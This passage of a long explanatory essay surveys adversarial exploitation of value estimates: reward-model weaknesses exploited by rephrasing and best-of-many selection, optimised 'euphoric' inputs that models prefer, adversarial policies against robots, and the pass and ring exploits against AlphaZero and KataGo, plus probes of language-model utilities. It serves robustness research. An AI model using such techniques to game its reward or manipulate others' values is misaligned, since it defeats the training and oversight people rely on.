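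| | Ordinary training: second-rated action | Ordinary training: lowest-rated action | Robust training: second-rated action | Robust training: lowest-rated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Freeway | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

For the ordinary agents, the lowest-rated action did more damage than the second-rated one, as it should. For the robust agents, the second-rated action did more damage in all three games, so their ranking of the actions they don't normally take was wrong. They also overestimated the value of the best action.

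Korkmaz gives a linear example of how this can happen. In one state, action A is worth 0.005 and action B is worth 0. In a second state, at a distance of 1 from the first, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 1. A linear value model that is correct in both states rates B above A from about 0.024 of the way between the first and the second. An attacker who can shift observations by 0.05 can therefore make the agent switch from A to B in the first state. Raising that state's estimates to 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B prevents this, because the switch then comes a third of the way along, but it makes the estimate for A 160 times its true value.

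The agent would have lost only 0.005 by switching. So training that protects the top action regardless of how much it matters can create a large value error to prevent a tiny loss. The error does no harm while the agent can take its top action, but it starts to matter if a safety rule blocks that action or a planner uses the estimates to compare this state with others.

### Testing reward models directly

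A reward model is an explicit value model for text, and testers can give it any response and read the score. In the simplest test, they change a response in a way that shouldn't matter and check whether the score changes.

*reWordBench* (2025) points out that putting a response in quotation marks preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a slightly lower score may be justified. It therefore makes the same change to a good response and a bad one and checks whether the reward model still ranks them correctly. An exploiter, however, would change only its own response. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) comes closer to this by changing only the better response in each pair. If a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly before the change and 60 after it, its win rate has dropped by 25 percent.

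Altering good responses tests whether a reward model can be made to underrate them, but training a system to get high scores would favour bad responses that the model overrates. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested for both errors in two process reward models, which score the steps of a chain of reasoning. Rephrasing the reasoning or making it wordier hardly changed the scores. When the testers replaced the question but kept the reasoning, so that the two no longer matched, the model from the Skywork series lowered its score sharply, by about 0.8 in most cases, but the model from the Qwen series still gave high scores. Stability under rephrasing is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, because a reward model that ignored the question would also pass that test.

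Even a narrow spread of scores can be exploited. If rephrasing an input changes its score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, someone who tries 100 versions and keeps the highest-scoring one raises the score by about 0.125 on average, by the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse.

Reward models learn to use style as a proxy for quality. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), features such as length help predict which response people preferred but are not the reason they preferred it.

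*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how features of a response related to its score from a small open reward model, using 160,800 pairs of responses for which people had recorded their preference. With other labelled features held constant, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, and eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that wasn't eloquent. These differences are correlations, but the researchers also had the responses rewritten, and a more positive tone often worsened the reward model's disagreement with people.

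In 26 percent of pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the response people had rejected. Some of these may not be errors. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the pairs, and where the reward model had disagreed with people both before and after training on this dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the people only 34 percent of the time. Some of the recorded preferences may have been careless or ambiguous, in which case the reward model's score was better than the preference it was judged against.

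Developers can repair some of these weaknesses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) identifies the internal features of a reward model that react to altered text and corrects for them. The correction works less well for paraphrases than for inserted patterns or hidden triggers, probably because the features that react to wording also represent meaning.

### Inputs that maximise a language model's preferences

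Researchers can measure a language model's preferences by repeatedly asking it to choose between two things. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues searched for the inputs that models prefer most. Ren told Fortune (2026) that the search optimises only for which of two options the model prefers.

They made these inputs, which they call euphorics, in several forms. Reinforcement learning produced texts, and one written for the model Qwen 2.5 72B lists warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. They also adjusted images of 256 by 256 pixels directly, using the gradient. A colour image of that size consists of 196,608 numbers, so the arithmetic of the linear example gives the search a great deal to work with. To people, the results look like noise, but models described kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman holding a baby.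 (A further form, the soft prompt, feeds numbers into the model in place of words.)

The Center for AI Safety reports that, in contrived comparisons, models chose euphoric texts, which describe things like a cozy afternoon, over saving a human life or curing cancer. It also reports that some models sought out these texts repeatedly in a way that resembled addiction. If these answers reflect anything the models would act on, they are large errors relative to the values the designers intended.

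That is uncertain, because the search rewards any input that makes the model pick it. As with the walking robots, an input can change an agent's choice without changing what it values. A text might trigger a habit of giving a certain answer when asked to compare two options, and a model that gives up a life in a hypothetical question makes no actual sacrifice.

Ren and colleagues answer that the inputs also change behaviour they were not optimised for. Models that receive a euphoric image report higher wellbeing, write in a more positive tone and are less likely to end a conversation. This supports the idea that one underlying state affects all of these measures. But a description of a happy afternoon, or an image in which the model sees kittens, could make it write more cheerfully just because it continues in the tone of its input. The drop in ended conversations is harder to explain this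 way.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes checking, among other things, whether several measures agree and whether the supposed state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The experiments provide some evidence on both points. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* discusses what to conclude when measures disagree, for instance when a model's answers turn positive but its written reasoning stays negative. If only the answers change, the model has probably just stopped expressing the state. If only some of the other measures change, it is unclear whether the model is in any such state at all.

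*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) notes that Ren and colleagues take no position on whether models feel anything. The question of exploits depends instead on whether the inputs would sway a model that has real work to do and something to lose, and choices between hypothetical options can't show that. These inputs differ from jailbreaks, which get a model to do what it was trained not to do.

### Whether values can be wrong by their own standard

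Byrnes pointed out that an agent that finds a strange way of making diamonds may be making no error by its own values. If those values are the standard, it is hard to see how any input could make them wrong.

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem about people. Learned systems tend to fail on unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, and Dai sees no reason why human values should be different. An AI sincerely trying to find out what people want most might in effect search for inputs that mislead them, such as irresistible entertainment or a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument.

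A reader objected that this makes sense for an image classifier, which can disagree with people or with the facts, but not for someone's values. A person's values may be inconsistent or change over time, but the reader considered these separate problems.

One answer is that the person may later regret the choice. Someone who spends years absorbed in a video game may come to wish they hadn't, and another commenter suggested that people, judging by their complete values, can recognise such traps even when part of them is drawn in. But an input may also change the person who later judges it. A convert to a cult may never regret joining, and it would be odd to conclude that only the most thorough manipulation does no wrong because it leaves no regret.

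Inconsistent judgements can reveal a mistake before anyone regrets it. If a reward model gives different scores to two wordings of the same answer, at least one score is wrong, even if nobody knows the right one. A model that chooses a pleasant paragraph over a human life, but puts lives first in every other context, has also made a mistake somewhere by its own standard. Checking for inconsistency doesn't show which judgement to give up, and it can't detect consistent errors.

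Dai's own answer is that human values probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations, and that outside it they produce more or less random answers. Dai doesn't think those answers should be treated as what the person really values. The reader replied that they would be indifferent between two completely alien situations, not random, and that any change of mind would come from learning more about the facts. They also asked why a random preference should count as wrong when all basic values are arbitrary in some sense.

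Dai had no definitive answer, but suggested that values a person learned in childhood, or can justify after long reflection, are less arbitrary than a preference caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. A random extrapolation seems more like the preference caused by the cosmic ray.

Dai then moved some way towards the reader's view. People apply their values to a mental picture of the world, and an input can corrupt that picture. An ineffective charity, for example, may appeal to donors because it misleads the part of the mind that judges how much good a gift will do. The donor's wish to help isn't mistaken, just as the agent in the three-state world can be right about the value of every state. This explains many cases without the puzzling idea that a value can be wrong about itself. It doesn't cover a moral argument that changes what someone wants without changing their picture of the facts.

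Each of these answers gives people some way to check a judgement. One commenter thought that people should often be able to notice faulty intuitions through explicit reasoning, and noted that it has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can each be used to check the other, and that people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning. Dai thinks the check often works against manipulation by other people but probably wouldn't withstand a much stronger search for misleading inputs. A manipulator can easily test whether an attempt has worked by seeing whether the person does what the manipulator wants. An AI defending that person would have to tell manipulation apart from a good argument, and no one has a comparably simple test for that.

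## Opponents that learn to exploit a player: the evidence from games

Most attackers can't edit what an agent observes. Another driver can brake hard in front of a self-driving car, but can't add noise to its camera image. An opponent in a game is similarly limited to legal moves. But it can practise against one particular player until it finds moves that player handles badly, and researchers have used this method to beat programs that play far better than any human.

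### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. A best response to a player is a strategy that does best against that player. Two strategies form an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. All equilibria give a player the same average payoff, the game value $v^*$, and an equilibrium strategy earns at least that much on average against any opponent.

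Exploitability measures how far a player can fall short of the game value. If $v(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average payoff of strategy $\pi$ against strategy $\sigma$, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = v^* - \min_\sigma v(\pi,\sigma)$$

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) average over both seats in games where the seats differ, for instance because one player moves first.

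In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the loser of each round pays the winner 1 dollar. The game value is 0. A player who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each can expect the following:

| The opponent always plays | The player's average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Rock | ½·0 + ¼·1 + ¼·(−1) = 0 |
| Paper | ½·(−1) + ¼·0 + ¼·1 = −0.25 |
| Scissors | ½·1 + ¼·(−1) + ¼·0 = 0.25 |

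The best response is to play paper every time, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who mixed the three moves would get an average of the three rows and could not do better. The player breaks even against opponents who choose at random, so a test against them would not reveal the weakness.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option with probability one third has an exploitability of 0. That player also wins nothing, on average, against someone who always plays rock, so being hard to exploit is different from being good at exploiting others. The best strategy against someone who always plays rock is to always play paper, but that strategy has an exploitability of 1 because scissors beats it every time.

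Exploitability is a cruder measure in chess and Go, which have no dice or hidden cards. If a program always plays the same move in the same position, its exploitability depends only on whether some sequence of moves beats it. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is therefore exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. They suggest also asking how much training an opponent needs to find a winning line.

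Computing an exact best response requires going through the whole game. This is barely feasible for a simple form of two-player poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$. But if one player's strategy stays fixed, the game becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning environment for the other, who can learn an approximate best response. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on the player's exploitability. If the opponent wins nothing, the player may be sound, or the opponent's training may have failed.

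### Why self-play leaves gaps

Many strong game programs learn by self-play, in which each copy is rewarded for finding the other's mistakes. This removes the weaknesses that are easy to find, but not necessarily the others.

Training a program to beat its previous version can leave it just as exploitable, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose the first version always plays rock and each new version learns the best response to the one before it. The second then always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Every version has an exploitability of 1, even though each new one beats its predecessor in every round and so looks like an improvement. This happens because strength in this game isn't transitive: paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock.

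If each version instead learns the best response to the average of all earlier versions, the average approaches the equilibrium of playing each move one third of the time. Idealised forms of self-play like this one provably reach an equilibrium, but the proofs do not cover a neural network that encounters only a tiny part of a large game.

Copies of a program also share its blind spots. Suppose both copies of a Go program rate a certain ring of stones as safe, although the opponent could capture it in ten moves. Neither copy tries to capture it, so the ring survives and its owner wins. Because the value model predicts the results of self-play correctly, the temporal-difference error stays near zero and training doesn't change the estimate. Against an opponent who attacks the ring, however, the model can predict a win in a game that the program loses. The stricter standard for a value estimate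 in games is therefore the result when both sides play as well as possible.

Often the copies don't even reach such a position, and the network has to extrapolate from ordinary ones.

### Robots that fall over at the sight of an opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested self-play agents on simulated robots. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained both by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many. The new blocker could observe what the runner did but had no access to its network, and was rewarded only at the end of each game.

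The new blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for the normal blocker. The new blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner lost its balance without being touched.

To find out whether the runner fell because of what it saw, Gleave and colleagues replaced its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. These are the shares of games the blocker won:

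| | Runner sees its opponent | Runner doesn't see its opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Blocker trained against this runner | 86% | 1% |

The runner did far better against the new blocker when it could not see it, although it needed its sight against a normal blocker. So the new blocker won by influencing what the runner observed, much as an attacker who alters sensor readings does, except that it could change only its own posture.

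Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not have this effect. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of games, although the runner had never trained against them either. The new blocker's postures were so effective because training had selected them for making the runner lose.

The attack was less reliable in sumo wrestling, where a robot loses as soon as it falls. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three humanoid opponents fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it, but the attacker did worse than a normal wrestler against the other two. It also did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers its opponent observes, since 15 numbers describe the joints of a four-legged body, compared with 24 for a humanoid one. This fits the idea that small changes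 to many inputs add up, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

Retraining the runner against its attacker lowered the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent. A runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against normal blockers. One retrained against both did better, but the normal blocker won 57 percent of games against it, up from 48 percent before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, by lying down in the runner's path and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the new attackers had to make physical contact instead of confusing the runner from a distance.

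### A Go program that passed and lost

Unlike the robots, which act on a policy alone during a game, programs in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, use a value model before every move. For any position, their neural network outputs an estimate of who will win and a prior, which is a probability for each possible move. A search then extends the position one line of play at a time, and each extension is called a visit. The search favors moves that have a high average value so far, or a high prior and few visits. At the end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

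Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent of the same type to find an approximate best response, letting it use the victim's policy to predict the victim's moves. They first checked the method on Leduc poker and liar's dice, two small games where they could compute the exact best response. With a neural network, the method found 86 to 97 percent of the available gain.

The small games also show that ordinary matches can understate how exploitable a player is. A near-equilibrium player won an average of 0.72 per game from one trained Leduc poker agent, but a best response would have won 2.39. By the best-response measure, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player that acted at random.

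For Go, they trained their own version of AlphaZero. Its policy network, without any search, won every game against two established Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The exploit that beat it depends on how a game of Go ends. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround empty territory, and the game ends when both pass. Human players then agree to remove any stones in enemy territory that could not be saved, and count the score. Most computer versions skip this step and treat every stone left on the board as alive, so a player has to capture such stones before passing.

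The trained opponent kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed. The computer counted the stones as they stood and gave the opponent the win. AlphaZero's value network had predicted until the end that AlphaZero would win, and it rated the position after the pass at 1.0, a certain win. In one instance, a deeper search put the value at only 0.23.

More search did not rescue the program, for several reasons that Timbers and colleagues trace in the search itself:

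1. The network gave passing a very low prior, so the search did not consider it until the very end of the game.
2. When the search did try a pass, the value network rated the result as a certain win.
3. Because of the low prior, the search couldn't explore the pass thoroughly enough to find its correct value. (The opponent's winning reply was itself a pass, so the low prior presumably hid that move too.)
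4. Even when a longer search did lower the estimate, passing already had so many visits that the program played it anyway.

Suppose the search has 800 visits and gives 500 of them to a pass while it still looks like a certain win. The other moves share the remaining 300, so none of them can overtake the pass, however far its estimate falls afterwards. Choosing the most-visited move is normally a sensible precaution against the optimizer's curse, since a move tried only once may have a high estimate by chance. Here it made the program act on an estimate that the search had already refuted.

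The opponent exploited this value error directly. If the value network had rated the final position as a loss, the pass would not have received those visits, and the opponent would have had no reason to aim for that position. The estimate of 1.0 was an error under the rules used, but human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, which would have made it correct. Timbers and colleagues guess that such boards appeared only at the start of training, and that the network later stopped rating them as losses.

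In the later version of this work, the opponent won 90 percent of games against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent when AlphaZero used 800 visits per move. Finding the exploit took much longer when AlphaZero searched more. In chess, the same method beat an early version of the agent but failed against versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the opponent never won a game and so had nothing to learn from, which makes its failure weak evidence that the chess agent had no exploitable errors.

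### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, using as much computation as a single V100 graphics chip would do in more than 15,000 days. Even without search, it can compete with top professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) chose it as their target in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

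The attacker could run any position through KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the weights. Anyone with a copy of a program can do the same. The attacker trained against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because it was being trained to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random play and would have lost every game against the finished program, so it first played an early version of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more and more.

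The first attacker exploited much the same weakness as AlphaZero's. It got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search, after training that used 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo's. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the attacker's win rate dropped to 15 percent, but it rose to 88 percent when the attacker fully simulated KataGo's search instead of modeling KataGo as playing straight from its policy network.

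Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass unless the only moves left were inside territory it could not lose. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the modified program, and this attacker found a more serious weakness.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker places stones in a part of the board where KataGo will surround them. KataGo's stones then form a ring, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. People can see the danger and save the ring in time, but KataGo usually leaves the ring undefended until the attacker can capture all of it.

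These results are for KataGo without the rule against early passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The attacker's win rate at ten million visits was measured over only 50 games, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. Search clearly helps KataGo, but no practical amount of it would have been enough to stop the attacker. The attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and searching further did not help it.

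The attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the results form a cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that in games like Go, strength becomes more transitive as players improve. This result is strong evidence that great skill does not guarantee transitivity.

The attacker needed 2,223 GPU-days of training, about 14 percent of what KataGo had used, but a person can play its strategy without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading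 programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

An exploit can therefore take a great deal of computation to discover and then be used by people who could never have found it themselves. It can also work against other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but an ordinary player of the attacker's strength would almost never win.

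### Errors of value, policy and search

KataGo might have lost these games because its value network misjudged the positions, because its policy did not suggest the right moves, or because its search explored the wrong lines of play. There is direct evidence of a value error. For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured the ring. The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

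The policy was also wrong, since KataGo lost every game when it played from the policy alone, without search. Errors in the policy and in the value estimates are hard to separate because the policy network is trained to imitate the results of the search, which relies on the value estimates. A wrong value estimate therefore leads to errors in the policy too.

Search can correct a value error only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates accurately. If the network rates a ring as safe until one move before its capture, the search has to look ahead almost to the capture. With three plausible moves at each turn, ten million visits cover every line to a depth of about 14 moves. KataGo's search follows some lines much further, but it selects them with the same network that misevaluates the ring. This probably explains why the attacker's win rate fell so slowly as KataGo searched more.

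In the AlphaZero case, by contrast, a longer search did show that the pass was bad, but the program's rule for choosing a move did not use that result. The robots' failure involved neither search nor a value model. Opponents learned to cause all three failures, but correcting a value model would have helped only the Go programs.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move, and only 119 of 2,050 games when the network used one visit. These results suggest that the attack had worked because KataGo misjudged the rings, although retraining may have changed other estimates too.

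Wang and colleagues continued to train the attacker against the corrected networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It then won 47 percent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent with 100,000. It still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. The renewed attack took more compute per percentage point of win rate than the first, so they thought it plausible that much more of the same corrective training would make KataGo require too much compute to exploit.

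### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether better defences could withstand attack. Go should be a favourable case because the programs are far better than people, attackers can only make legal moves, and a program doesn't have to give up strength in normal games to be secure. People can also explain the known weakness to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues wanted a program that makes no losing blunder a human would avoid, that takes a lot of compute to train an attacker against, and that can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

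Tseng and colleagues first tested the defence KataGo's developers were already using, which by then had more positions and over twice as much training on them. For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for a ring stretching across the board. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it reached the level of top human players.

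Each defended program did well against the attackers it had trained on, or at least made attacks more expensive. The researchers then trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move for the defended program | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023 network) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
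| Added positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

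(The figure of 27 percent comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.)

The gift attack was new, and *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the research, describes how it works. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones without giving anything up. KataGo then tries to recapture, but Go's superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker uses the extra move to rescue a group that had been almost certain to be captured. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the superko rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues note that the gift would have been pointless even without the rule.

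The gift attack lost much of its effect when KataGo searched more, probably because the mistake's consequences appear within two or three moves. Rings take much longer to capture, and attacks on them remained more effective as search increased. Deeper search therefore protects a program more when the consequences of a misjudgement appear sooner.

In the nine-round defence, the corrections carried over poorly from one attack to the next. After each round, KataGo beat the latest attacker in more than 95 percent of games with 256 visits per move, and it kept beating the older attackers too. Yet every attacker in the series won by capturing a ring. The attackers varied the ring's size, its place on the board and the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo apparently learned to handle each variation without learning what the variations have in common.

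The defence had some success. The separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games against the defended KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. The original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo at far higher search budgets. The attacker from the last round did better, winning 42 percent of games even at 65,536 visits, and its training used about a quarter as much compute as the defended program's.

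Defending against one known attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo. The defender has to do both in this method, so the computation needed to find new attacks limits how many the program can learn from, while an outsider needs only one attack that the program has not trained against. Tseng and colleagues hope that faster ways of generating varied attacks could change this. They also suggest programs that keep learning while attackers probe them, since all the attacks depended on practising against a player that did not change.

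At 512 visits, the vision transformer lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original attacker, which had never played against it. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Convolutional networks are therefore not the only source of the problem, and Tseng and colleagues considered self-play the most likely remaining cause.

### Later networks

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) complicates both conclusions. It presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, tested on 24 recorded games of the original attacker against KataGo. Compared with a purely convolutional network, the mixed network reduced the mean squared error of the value estimates for rings from 2.58 to 1.07. On AlphaZero's usual scale, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, the highest possible mean squared error is 4. The estimated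 probability that the attack would succeed fell from 70 to 24 percent. The mixed network also played better Go in general.

So the architecture seems to matter, even though a pure vision transformer did not solve the problem. But Ju and colleagues used games played by an attacker that had never faced their network, and the programs in the earlier experiments also did well against old attackers.

Both of their networks for the full-sized board were trained on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play. The convolutional one still misjudged rings badly, so self-play can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that rings are rare in ordinary games, whether people or programs play them, and a network extrapolates wrongly from the groups it was trained on.

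David Wu, who created KataGo, gives a similar explanation in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. An eye is usually false, and offers no safety, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. This rule of thumb fails for a group that loops back on itself, because two eyes that look false can keep such a group alive. This also surprises people at first, but they can usually grasp it after a few examples.

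Wu says the added examples have led KataGo to correctly judge the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he still regards the problem as unsolved. Rings can differ in size, eyes, the number of empty points around them, and which other groups are fighting them for survival. These features combine in far more ways than training data can cover, so the network will still fail on some combinations.

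KataGo's networks have changed since these attacks. According to its training log, the project released its first transformer models in July 2026, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, and began using them for self-play in late August. The evidence conflicts on how robust they will be, since the vision transformer was defeated but the mixed network judged rings better. Old recordings won't settle the question, so someone would have to train a new attacker against the new networks and keep training it after its first failures.

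## Language-model agents facing people and other agents

A language model that runs a shop or negotiates a price writes messages and sometimes agrees to a bad deal. Unlike a Go program, it doesn't assign a numerical value to its position. The customer has exploited a value error only if the model contains something that works like a value model and an error in that part caused the deal.

### Preferences in a model's answers

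One way to look for values is to ask for a great many choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and had them answer only "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility to each outcome, which they treated as normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $d$ be the mean utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $s^2$ be the sum of their variances. The model then chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

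$$\Phi(d/s)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If both variances are 0.5, an outcome whose mean utility is 1 higher than the other's wins 84 percent of the time.

If utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predict the rest, a single ranking describes the model's choices well. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

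A consistent ranking can still be wrong by the designers' standard. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which OpenAI presumably never intended. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. If so, an error found in one model may be exploitable in others too.

### Value estimates inside the network

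Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. In the largest models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the open models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000, and trained a probe to predict the tasks' utilities. In Gemma, they then added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the change, Gemma chose the first task from about 1 to 99 percent of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

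These estimates depend on the character the model is playing, much as the value of a chess position depends on who will play it. In Gemma, the probe rated harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones by default, but 1.15 points below them when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. Someone who can change the character may not need to find any error in the default assistant's values.

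Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something closer to a critic. They used temporal-difference learning to train a probe that predicts whether a model will solve a problem, and tested it on activations from before the model began its answer. Fewer than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer were enough for the prediction. Silencing the most important 1 percent in a single layer lowered one model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 percent to between 1.2 and 37 percent, depending on the layer. Silencing random neurons made little difference. Silencing the important neurons in one layer hardly affected performance on two tests of factual recall.

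Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. The neurons they picked may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations, and silencing such neurons could do damage regardless of what they represent.

So language models seem to contain parts that resemble a value model in particular settings, but neither experiment shows that such a part determines whether a shopkeeper grants a discount.

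### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked high in the model's preferences in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of language models compared the two entries without knowing which version each came from.

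| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the version named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, compared with a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging to make an effort, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, compared with "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome did not reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging reliably improved it in 25 of them, so the tasks and judges were sensitive enough to show a difference.

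This is good evidence that offering these models an outcome they say they like doesn't improve their work. It is weaker evidence about trading, because accepting an offer is a choice, and the utilities predict choices. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier experiment in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. The same doubts apply to the inputs that the Center for AI Safety optimised so that models would choose them.

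Other critics doubt that a model has a single set of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several rankings, and cites evidence that the model's judgements shift with the order of the options and the wording of the question.

A mixture of consistent rankings can produce inconsistent choices. Suppose a model ranks three options A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times out of three.

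### Money pumps

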